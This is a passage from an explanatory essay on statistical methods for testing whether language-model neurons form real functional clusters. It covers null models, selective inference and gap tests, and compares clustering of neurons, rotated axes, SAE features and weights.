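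Pvclust resamples the columns, which for a tree of neurons tests whether a branch would survive a different choice of phenomena. However, BLiMP's categories differ in size, and this affects the result. About 13% of resamples would contain neither of the two ellipsis sets, while almost none would lack all 16 agreement sets. An agreement branch would therefore look more stable than an ellipsis branch even if the neurons were equally distinct.

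Pvclust can also miss real groups. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated three groups of 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, with their centres at the corners of a triangle. When the centres were 8 standard deviations apart, pvclust found no evidence of three groups in any of 100 simulations, while the best version of their own method found them in 84. At 20 standard deviations, pvclust found them in 52 simulations and their method in all 100. The comparison may favour their own method, but pvclust's failure to find such distant groups is still a concern.

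In consensus clustering, the researcher repeatedly clusters a random subset of the neurons, such as 80%, and records how often each pair ends up in the same cluster. If the groups are clear, most pairs are together in nearly all runs or in almost none. The proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC) is the share of pairs in between, so a low PAC indicates stable clusters.

Consensus clustering can find stable groups in data that have none. A square cloud of points has no groups, but its corners can lead almost every run to the same four-way division. When John and colleagues simulated a single cluster, PAC selected ten groups, the largest number they tried. A related method, based on non-negative matrix factorisation and a cophenetic coefficient, selected two.

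M3C calculates PAC for many artificial datasets that contain one cluster but keep the correlations in the real data. Comparing the real data's PAC with theirs gives a p-value for each number of groups. When applied to seven published medical datasets, M3C found no significant structure in two. In one of those two, researchers had cut a dendrogram to define seven subtypes of lupus, but the lowest p-value for any number of groups was 0.15. Only one of the other five datasets kept its original number of groups. The nonsignificant result doesn't prove that lupus has no subtypes, because the dataset may have been too small to reveal them.

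### Why an ordinary t-test is invalid

A researcher who has found an "agreement cluster" may want to test whether its neurons score higher on agreement than those in another cluster. An ordinary t-test is circular here because the same scores defined the clusters. This is why comparing two halves of a single bell curve gave a t of about 13 in the previous section.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points, each drawn from a single round cloud with no real clusters. They cut each dataset's average-linkage tree into three clusters and tested for a difference between two of them. The standard test they used did not account for the clustering, and its p-values were far too small.

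Clustering half of the neurons and testing the other half doesn't solve this, because the researcher still has to assign the second half to clusters using the same scores that the test will compare. Gao and colleagues found that the p-values remained far too small, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) makes the same point about k-means.

Splitting the sentences instead, as the previous section recommended, works better. If all neurons had the same true profile and their errors were independent, a t-test on the new scores would be valid. But if the true agreement scores form a gradient, the test will correctly detect a difference between neurons at the upper and lower ends, whether or not there are two types of neuron.

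Gao and colleagues instead correct the p-value for the clustering, an approach called selective inference. Their basic idea is:

p = chance of a difference at least this large, given that the algorithm found these two clusters

To calculate it, they imagine moving the two clusters closer together or further apart, with everything else fixed, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one example, the cluster means are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of 2.8 or more, since a smaller distance would never have led to this test. The calculation is exact for single, average and Ward linkage with squared Euclidean distance, but for complete linkage it has to be approximated by simulation.

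*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the method to test one feature at a time. A researcher would need this version to test whether one cluster responds more strongly than another to a particular phenomenon.

Several of the method's assumptions fit neurons poorly. The distance between two profiles must depend only on the difference between them, which excludes cosine and correlation distance. The errors must be independent, but neurons scored on the same sentences share some error. The researcher must also know the amount of noise. Gao and colleagues show that an overestimate is safe in large samples, though it makes real differences harder to detect. Scoring the neurons separately on two halves of the sentences would give a more direct estimate.

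Even if these problems were solved, a low p-value would only show that the clusters' true average profiles differ. The two halves of a gradient also differ in this way, so they would pass this test, as with the split sentences.

### Is each split more than chance?

Kimes and colleagues test the joins in the tree directly. Their null model is a single Gaussian cloud, which is a bell curve in several dimensions. At each join they follow these steps:

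1. Fit a Gaussian cloud to the items below the join, keeping their overall spread and correlations.
2. Draw 1,000 artificial datasets of the same size from this cloud and cluster each one in the same way.
3. Calculate how strongly each dataset splits into two, for example with the cluster index below.
4. Take the share of artificial datasets that split more strongly than the real one as the p-value.

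cluster index = variation within the two groups / total variation

A low index means two tight groups. Testing starts at the top of the tree and continues below a join only if that join is significant. This rule matters because half of a Gaussian cloud is not itself Gaussian, so a test below a meaningless split could easily find a "significant" one. The cutoff also becomes stricter for smaller branches:

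cutoff = 0.05 × (items below the join − 1) / (items in the whole tree − 1)

For a branch of 100 neurons in a tree of 10,000, the p-value cutoff is about 0.0005. Establishing a p-value that small by counting artificial datasets would require at least 2,000 of them, so Kimes and colleagues also estimate p-values by fitting a bell curve to the indices from the artificial datasets.

In a test on 300 tumour samples from three known types of cancer, the method found significant splits between the types and no further splits within them. It is less likely to separate groups that are close together. In simulations with three groups of 50 points along a line in two dimensions, it found all three groups in 87 of 100 runs when neighbouring centres were 4 standard deviations apart, but in only 29 when they were 3 apart.

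For trees of phenomena, the table has few items and a very large number of neurons describing them. Kimes and colleagues designed their method for such data, and *U-statistical inference for hierarchical clustering* (2018) offers an alternative.

The main weakness of the test is that it detects any departure from a Gaussian cloud, not just separate groups. The 1,024 neurons from the previous section, for example, have scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Ward's linkage splits them in half, which gives a cluster index of 0.25. The best split of a bell curve has an index of about 0.36, and with this many neurons chance would typically change that by only 0.01. The test would therefore find overwhelming evidence of two clusters, even though there is no gap in the scores.

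The same weakness makes the test unsuitable for neurons selected for their sensitivity. These neurons come from the edges of the distribution, so they won't form a Gaussian cloud even if the full population does. With thousands of neurons, the test is almost guaranteed to give a significant result.

### How the null model decides the verdict

Most of these tests can give opposite results with different null models. Suppose neurons' scores on two agreement sets form a single Gaussian cloud and correlate at 0.9. The cloud is long and thin, and cutting it across the middle gives a cluster index of 0.40. Shuffling each set's scores separately across neurons removes the correlation and makes the cloud round, so the best split has an index of 0.68. The real neurons therefore seem to form two tight groups when compared with the shuffled data, but not when compared with a Gaussian cloud that has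 the same correlation, since its index is also 0.40.

Shuffling columns is a very easy test to pass, since almost any table of neuron scores has correlated columns. A Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations is a better null model, but it doesn't reproduce uneven score distributions. Absolute scores, for instance, can't be negative, and many may be near zero while a few are very large.

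One way to reproduce both features is to generate a Gaussian cloud and then replace its values with the real ones. In each column, the neuron with the largest artificial score gets the largest real score, the next gets the second largest, and so on. This keeps each phenomenon's scores exactly and the correlations approximately:

| Null model | Distribution of each phenomenon's scores | Correlations | Main risk |
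|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column | Kept | Destroyed | Shared gradients look like modules |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | Replaced by bell curves | Kept | Skewed or evenly spread scores look like modules |
| Gaussian with the real values substituted | Kept | Approximately kept | Real modules may be hidden |

The third model reproduces the evenly spaced neurons exactly, so the test no longer detects the false module. But if a real module appears as a separate hump in one column, the model reproduces that hump too, and the test may miss the module. A result that passes the test with the third model is therefore more convincing than one that passes only with the first, but a failure is less informative.

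Whichever null model researchers use, they should run the artificial data through the entire procedure. If a study keeps only the top 1% of neurons, the null model should represent all the neurons, and the researchers should select the top 1% of the artificial neurons in the same way. The comparison then accounts for any gap that the selection creates.

Researchers can also test directly for a gap between clusters. Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of numbers departs from having a single peak. Its reference is an even spread, so evenly spaced neurons aren't mistaken for separate clusters. A researcher could use half of the neurons to find two clusters and draw a line through their means, then apply the test to the positions of the other half along that line. This avoids the problem with splitting neurons that Gao and colleagues describe, because the researcher doesn't have to assign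 the second half to clusters.

The dip test can miss real groups that overlap. Two equally large bell curves with the same standard deviation combine into a single peak if their means are less than two standard deviations apart. Measurement noise widens both curves, so using more sentences per phenomenon could reveal a hidden dip.

### What theory rules out

No clustering method can satisfy every reasonable requirement. In 2002, Jon Kleinberg proved that no method for dividing items into groups can have all three of these properties:

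- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them doesn't change the groups.

Single linkage can satisfy any two of richness, scale invariance and consistency, depending on how the tree is cut. Cutting it into a fixed number of groups violates richness, cutting at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency, and cutting at a fixed height violates scale invariance. A fixed height is a practical problem with t-statistics, because doubling the number of sentences multiplies the t-statistics by about 1.4, so the same neurons could fall into different groups at the same height.

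Clustering can still be useful despite this theorem. Consistency is a questionable requirement, because shrinking some distances within a group could turn it into two tight subgroups, and a good method might then separate them. The theorem also concerns a single division into groups, whereas a dendrogram records a series of nested divisions. In practice, researchers always have to choose where to cut the dendrogram, because the data alone don't determine it.

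Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli studied the whole tree in 2010 and reached a more positive result. They proved that single linkage is the only hierarchical method that satisfies a particular set of basic conditions. They also proved that it is stable, meaning that if no distance changes by more than a given amount, neither does any joining height.

Average and complete linkage don't have this guarantee. Suppose three neurons score 0, 1 and 2.01. Complete linkage joins the first two, then adds the third at a height of 2.01. If the second neuron's score rises to 1.01, it joins the third neuron instead, at a height of 1.00. A change of 0.01 in one score therefore roughly halves the height at which the second and third neurons meet. With single linkage, that height changes only from 1.01 to 1.00.

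Stable single-linkage trees aren't necessarily useful, because single linkage still connects very different neurons through chains of intermediate ones. But the stability result is a good reason to check average-linkage trees by rebuilding them from slightly altered scores, especially when many distances are nearly equal.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for over a decade about whether biological neurons form categories. Their evidence is relevant because they also describe each neuron by a profile of its responses and look for clusters among the profiles.

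Some of the clearest clusters come from brain scans. In 2012, Vul, Lashkari and colleagues grouped voxels in the human visual system by their responses to individual images, without specifying in advance which images belonged together. The dominant profiles were selective for faces, places and bodies. This is good evidence that those categories don't just reflect researchers' expectations. It doesn't show that single neurons fall into types, because each voxel contains a very large number of neurons.

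Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, examined single neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, a region involved in many behaviours, to find out whether these behaviours rely on distinct categories of neuron or on one population used in different ways. The evidence supported a single population. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite for the orbitofrontal cortex, where they found groups of neurons that each represented a particular decision variable.

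Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, applied one test to 43 regions of the mouse cortex, using recordings of 13,733 neurons made while the mice turned a wheel to move an image on a screen. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, such as the side the image appeared on, the mouse's choice and the speed of the wheel. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, much like a sensitivity profile.

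They then clustered the neurons in each region with k-means, calculated the silhouette, and compared it with the silhouettes of Gaussian data that had the same number of neurons, mean and covariance. Only a few regions, all primary sensory areas, had significant clusters. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the responses everywhere else looked like an undefined blob. The regions tested included parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, so this result also contrasts with Hirokawa and colleagues' finding, though the animals, tasks and variables differed.

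When Posani and colleagues combined neurons from several regions, clusters did appear, and they reflected the brain's large-scale organisation. The equivalent in a language model would be clusters that appear across layers but not within any one layer.

The researchers could have missed weak clusters because the average region had only about 320 neurons, even before they removed those that their statistical model predicted poorly. They report that changing the threshold for removal didn't affect the results. Eight variables may also be too few to separate neurons that differ in other ways.

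Stefano Fusi, one of the *Nature* study's senior authors, thinks earlier neuroscientists went wrong by "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood" (Columbia University, 2026). Studies that cluster only a language model's most sensitive neurons risk a similar mistake.

Sample size is much less of a problem in language models. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, more than the whole mouse dataset. A sample this large makes weak clusters easier to detect, but also makes trivial departures from the null model statistically significant. Researchers should therefore report the size of the separation as well as the p-value.

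### A protocol for language models

These tests suggest an order of work for a study that clusters neurons by their sensitivity profiles:

1. Choose the score, distance, linkage, cut and null model before looking at any groups, and set aside some sentences for later tests.
2. Score every neuron on two separate halves of the remaining sentences and report how well its two profiles agree.
3. Use the same number of test sets from each grammatical category, so that large categories don't dominate the distances.
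4. Cluster all the neurons in one layer, or a random sample of them, before selecting the most sensitive neurons or combining layers.
5. Compare the separation of the groups with at least 1,000 null datasets that keep the correlations and go through the same procedure. Test the splits from the top of the tree down.
6. Test whether there is a gap between neighbouring groups.
7. Compare the groups from the two halves of the sentences, and check that their ARI is higher than in the null data. Then repeat the comparison with another benchmark.
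8. Report the ARI between the chosen groups and those from other reasonable distances and linkage methods.
9. Disable each group and measure the effect on every phenomenon, using the sentences set aside at the start.

Another useful test is to plant an artificial module in the null data, for example by giving 200 neurons similar profiles. If the procedure can't find it, then failing to find a module of that size in the real model is only weak evidence that none exists.

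Published studies have taken several of these steps, though sometimes for a different purpose:

| Step | Studies that have taken it |
|---|---|
| Group all units, not only the most sensitive | Dalvi and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Group each layer separately | Zhang and colleagues |
| Check consistency with separate sentences | Kryvosheieva and colleagues, for lists of top units |
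| Compare groups with random ones | Zhang and colleagues |
| Compare groups with a null model that keeps correlations | None of the studies discussed here |
| Require a gap between groups | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, for languages |
| Try other clustering methods | Dalvi and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* |
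| Disrupt groups found by clustering | Zhang and colleagues |
| Disable one task's neurons and test other tasks | Han and colleagues, for lists of top neurons |

The abstract of *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* mentions none of these checks.

The missing comparison, with a null model that keeps correlations, would not take an unusual amount of computation. With the nearest-neighbour chain method, clustering 1,000 null datasets, each the size of one Llama-3.1-8B layer, would take about as many steps as clustering all 32 layers together once.

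## Do the same modules appear when something other than single neurons is clustered?

A grouping of neurons can pass every test for gaps and stability and still depend on the decision to describe the model neuron by neuron. Researchers can describe the same activations with other units, such as rotated axes or features learned by a second network. They can also ignore activations and group neurons by their weights. Recent work makes a fairly strong case that MLP neurons are meaningful units. It is much less clear whether the alternatives would produce the same modules, because the studies that cluster other things mostly looked at different models and abilities.

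### Neurons that do more than one job

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. The directions overlap, but this causes few errors as long as the features are rarely active together. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

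| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. Clustering the two neurons can produce at most two groups, so it can't recover the three features.

Mixed neurons also distort larger trees. Suppose 100 neurons respond only to agreement, 100 only to "ever" and "any", and 100 equally to both. The cosine distance is 1 between the two kinds of specialist and 0.29 between either kind and the mixed neurons. With average linkage, the mixed neurons merge with one kind of specialist at 0.29, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which. The other specialists join at 0.65. A cut at 0.2 therefore gives three modules, and a cut at 0.5 gives two, with all the mixed neurons grouped with one kind of specialist. Neither cut shows that the model has two abilities that share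 100 neurons. A method that allows overlapping groups would represent this better, but it would not produce a simple tree.

Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, cites a 2013 study of vision models in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The features also barely resembled the neurons that correlated best with them.

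In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire challenged this view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, as about 90% of neuron "poles", which apparently means that each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately.

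The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading these figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The figures also depend on what counts as one meaning. For example, Cammarata treats a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as representing a single idea with offshoots. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose.

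For clustering, why neurons respond to several features matters more than the exact percentage that do. If the cause is superposition, the features that share a neuron are unrelated, so a cluster of mixed neurons is no evidence that two rules of grammar belong together. If Cammarata is right that neurons start with one idea and extend to related ones, a shared neuron is a clue to how the model generalises, and mixed profiles are worth clustering.

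### What happens when the axes rotate?

A rotation replaces the n recorded activations with n new units, each a weighted mix of the old ones, without changing any distance between inputs. For two sentences with activation vectors x and y, and a rotation R:

‖Rx − Ry‖ = ‖x − y‖

Clustering sentences by Euclidean distance therefore gives the same tree before and after. Clustering phenomena does too, if each phenomenon is represented by its whole pattern of activation differences.

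Rotating the axes does change neuron profiles. Suppose the scores are plain activation differences, and neuron A scores 0.8 on agreement and 0 on "ever" and "any", while neuron C scores the reverse. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one new unit scores 0.57 on both phenomena, and the other scores −0.57 and 0.57. The rotation has replaced two specialized neurons with two units that respond equally strongly to both phenomena. It also changes the lists of top units, so the overlaps that Kryvosheieva and colleagues and Han and colleagues measured depend on the choice of axes, even though they compare phenomena.

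As a control, a researcher can rotate the recorded activations at random, score and cluster the new units in the same way, and repeat this many times. If the original tree is no clearer than the rotated ones, the modules don't depend on using single neurons as the units.

The mathematics gives a good idea of what the rotated trees will look like. Let X be the table of activation differences, with a row for each neuron. The rotated table is RX, and because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

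(RX)ᵀ(RX) = XᵀX

A rotation leaves XᵀX unchanged, so it preserves how strongly each pair of phenomena varies together across neurons. Each new unit also mixes thousands of neurons, so its scores tend towards a bell curve unless a few outliers dominate. A random rotation therefore produces something close to the Gaussian null model with the same correlations, but from real activations. It also has the same weakness, because skewed scores can look like modules.

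Modules that disappear under rotation could still be real, but only if there is a reason for the model's structure to align with those particular axes. For MLP neurons, the nonlinear function provides one, and interpretability researchers call axes of this kind a privileged basis. There is less reason to expect this alignment in residual-stream units.

### The recent case for neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether the privileged basis matters in practice. They ranked the units of Llama-3.1-8B by their influence on subject-verb agreement, using 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence templates, then evaluated the top units on 40 new pairs. They kept those units active, replaced all the others with their averages, and calculated:

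faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. In the reverse test, they removed only the circuit, which should destroy the preference. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests and were about as small as those built from SAE features. Circuits built from the MLP's outputs had to be about 100 times as large.

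That last comparison supports the neuron basis, but it changes more than the axes, because each MLP in this model compresses 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs. Rotating the 14,336 activations and searching for a circuit again would isolate the effect of the axes.

A small circuit is also not necessarily the model's agreement module. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen neuron group in pre-trained models from three families, and concluded that the group sufficient for a behaviour need not be unique. In one experiment, ablating the same neurons by setting their activations to zero and by replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results.

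If neurons were arbitrary axes, the same ones would be unlikely to turn up in separately trained models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons whenever each was the other's best match by correlation. They call these Rosetta neurons. The number of matches grew with the total number of neurons, N, as follows:

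matches = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that 50-fold increase, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to between 14% and 31% of its value in the smallest model. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, which shows that the matching procedure doesn't create the pattern.

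Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others stayed unselective. In language models, they measured selectivity by how narrowly a neuron's output concentrates on a few vocabulary items. A neuron that raises the probability of every plural verb would look unselective by this measure, even if it handled only agreement. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how many neurons specialize in grammar, and to whether a growing majority of mixed neurons could make it harder to cluster all the neurons of a large model.

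*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for single neurons among learned features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The study examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The share depends on how the transcoder is trained, though. In several transcoders trained for the study on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations.

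The features that copied neurons were also more reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting points, 9,800 of 32,000 features appeared in both, including 7,600 that copied neurons. With a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both, and about half of them copied neurons.

Another test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Their similarity was about 0.3 with all the transcoder's features, about the same with the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 with the remaining features. This result favours neurons, but the test is not entirely fair, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one contribution from each neuron, which gives an advantage to features that copy neurons.

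Neurons were much worse than transcoder features at detecting rare, specific things, such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase for 75.6% of phrases, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features only at their highest activations. Over a wider range of activations, what they responded to was noticeably more mixed.

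Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that strong activations are similarly important in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's expert neuron activations on each forward pass increased its loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then clustered those patterns into "modes", or computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Another model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

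These numbers favour the neuron basis only if other axes do worse on the same tests, which is why Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions. For a fair comparison, neurons, learned features and random directions should all have the same kind of threshold on their activations. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early forum post, points out that learned features come with a threshold that removes weak activations, which could make them look more interpretable for reasons unrelated to their direction. Without the threshold, the features were still more interpretable than both neurons and random directions.

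According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron's activations on BLiMP sentences follow the same distribution as on ordinary text, only about 60 of every 1,000 sentences will produce activations that strong. A sensitivity profile that averages over all the sentences would then mostly describe weak activations, where neurons have the least influence and mix unrelated features the most. Researchers could check this by scoring only the sentences that activate a neuron strongly, though many neurons would have too few of them.

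*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because each side responds to a different input direction. The table to be clustered would then have two rows per neuron, and a neuron whose two sides have unrelated functions could appear in two branches of the tree. Clustering by absolute correlation would undo this separation, because it treats opposite profiles as identical.

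### Clusters of learned features

If superposition is common, it makes sense to cluster SAE features instead of neurons. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* with features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They divided text into blocks of 256 tokens, recorded which features were active in each block, and grouped features that tended to be active in the same blocks.

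They compared several measures of co-occurrence, and an invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose there are 10,000 blocks. Two rare features are each active in 100 blocks, but never together. Two common features are each active in 5,000 blocks and overlap in 2,500, exactly as chance predicts. Neither pair is related:

| | Simple matching | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare features | 0.98 | 0 | −0.01 |
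| Two common features | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

Simple matching is the share of blocks in which the features are both active or both inactive, so it makes any two rare features look almost identical. Jaccard ignores blocks where both are inactive, but still gives common features a high score. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

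Each n is the number of blocks where both features are active (n₁₁), neither is (n₀₀), or only one is (n₁₀ and n₀₁). Phi is close to zero for both unrelated pairs.

Li and colleagues then found that features that are active together also point in similar directions, far more than they would if the geometry were random. Measuring co-activation with phi gave the best match. One of the groups, which they call lobes, consisted mostly of features for mathematics and code.

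Their null model is a good test of whether co-occurrence and direction are related, but it doesn't test whether the lobes are separate. A smooth gradient from prose to code would also make co-occurring features point in similar directions. The blocks are much too long for studying grammar. Nearly every block of 256 tokens contains a verb that agrees with its subject, so general agreement features would be active in almost all of them, leaving little variation to correlate. The method is better suited to finding topics and types of document, and its lobes resemble the prompt-based modules of Yu and colleagues more than clusters for particular rules. Scoring SAE features on minimal pairs would allow a much closer comparison with neuron profiles.

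Later studies raise doubts about the features but don't test the lobes. If SAEs are as unstable as the transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, retraining them would change many of the features in a lobe. The lobe might still appear, since different features can divide up the same subject matter. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that SAEs get similar interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or random. Good labels for the features in a cluster are therefore weak evidence that the model learned the cluster. Running the procedure on a random transformer, and on several SAEs for the trained one, would address both doubts.

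### Clusters from weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons without using any activations. They treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute weights between them are the strengths of the links. Their method looks for groups with a low normalised cut:

normalised cut = sum over groups of (weight of links leaving the group / total link weight of the group's neurons)

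Suppose two groups each have internal links with a total weight of 40, and the links between them have a total weight of 20. Each group's denominator counts internal links twice, once for each end, so it is 2 × 40 + 20 = 100, and the normalised cut is 20/100 + 20/100 = 0.4. If the same total weight were spread evenly, half of it would cross between the groups and the normalised cut would be 1.

An algorithm can find a fairly good way to divide a network into groups even when the weights are random, so Filan and colleagues also clustered networks with shuffled weights. Trained networks, mostly image classifiers, were often easier to divide than shuffled ones. This shows that training can create structure in the weights, but it doesn't show that the groups have separate functions.

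In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) grouped the neurons of image classifiers by their weights and, separately, by correlations between their activations. They then tested how much each group mattered to performance and how consistently its neurons responded to the same kinds of input. Both methods, even the one that used only weights, found groups that were more important and more coherent than random groups.

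In a transformer, where neurons affect each other only through the residual stream, a researcher could define the link from neuron i to a neuron j in a later layer as:

link(i → j) = wⱼ · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, and wⱼ is the set of weights neuron j uses to read it. A gated neuron has two sets of reading weights, so it would need two links. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these products, which is an advantage over clustering residual-stream units. But the formula ignores the attention and normalisation steps between the two neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion such pairs.

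A smaller graph would be more practical. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 neurons most important for agreement and estimated how strongly they influence each other on actual prompts. About 100,000 of the links were enough to reach a faithfulness above 80%. This graph combines weights with activations, and the normalised cut could show whether it divides into parts. The image-classifier results are encouraging for this kind of analysis, but they don't establish that language models have structural modules for grammar.

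### Has anyone compared the methods on one model?

The same modules appear only partly when other units are clustered. Hod and colleagues applied weight-based and activation-based clustering to the same image classifiers, but they mainly tested whether each grouping beat random groups, not whether the two agreed. Li and colleagues compared co-occurrence with direction in one language model, but used the same SAE features for both. Neither comparison shows whether clusters of neurons for grammatical phenomena would reappear with other units.

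The closest match between neurons and learned features comes from arithmetic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found features in three transcoders that correspond to 28 neurons an earlier study had linked to addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing those features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The same group of units therefore matters for addition whether it is described as neurons or as features, though this isn't very surprising when the features are near-copies of the neurons.

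Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These match the groups that earlier researchers had found with transcoder features in another model. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered Llama's top answer. But Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and already knew the earlier categories, so the match isn't independent evidence. They say the field needs more principled ways to cluster the neurons in a circuit.

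A direct test for grammar would score one model's neurons and SAE features on the same BLiMP sets. Neurons and features are different units, so the rows of the two tables can't be compared directly. But both tables have the same 67 columns, so a researcher could build a tree of phenomena from the top units in each table and calculate the ARI between the two trees' groups. Weight-based clusters and profile clusters both contain neurons, so their ARI can be calculated directly.

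If SAE features formed the same groups as neurons, that would be good evidence that the groups don't depend on using single neurons as the units. The agreement could still come from problems with the benchmark, because both clusterings would use the same templates and near-duplicate tests. Agreement with weight-based clusters would be more convincing because those clusters are computed without BLiMP sentences. Weights and profiles both vary with depth, so the comparison would have to be made within layers or against shuffled data that keep each neuron's layer.

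Disagreement between the neuron and SAE clusters would be harder to interpret. If the neuron clusters were no clearer than those found after rotation, but the SAE clusters recurred with every new starting point, neurons would probably be the wrong units. If the neuron clusters were clearer than the rotated ones but the SAE clusters kept changing, the SAE would be the more likely problem. Both could also be stable and still differ, for example if neurons grouped by the kind of error and SAE features by the words involved. The model then wouldn't have a single correct set of modules, and the better grouping would be the one that more accurately predicts what happens when researchers disable its members.
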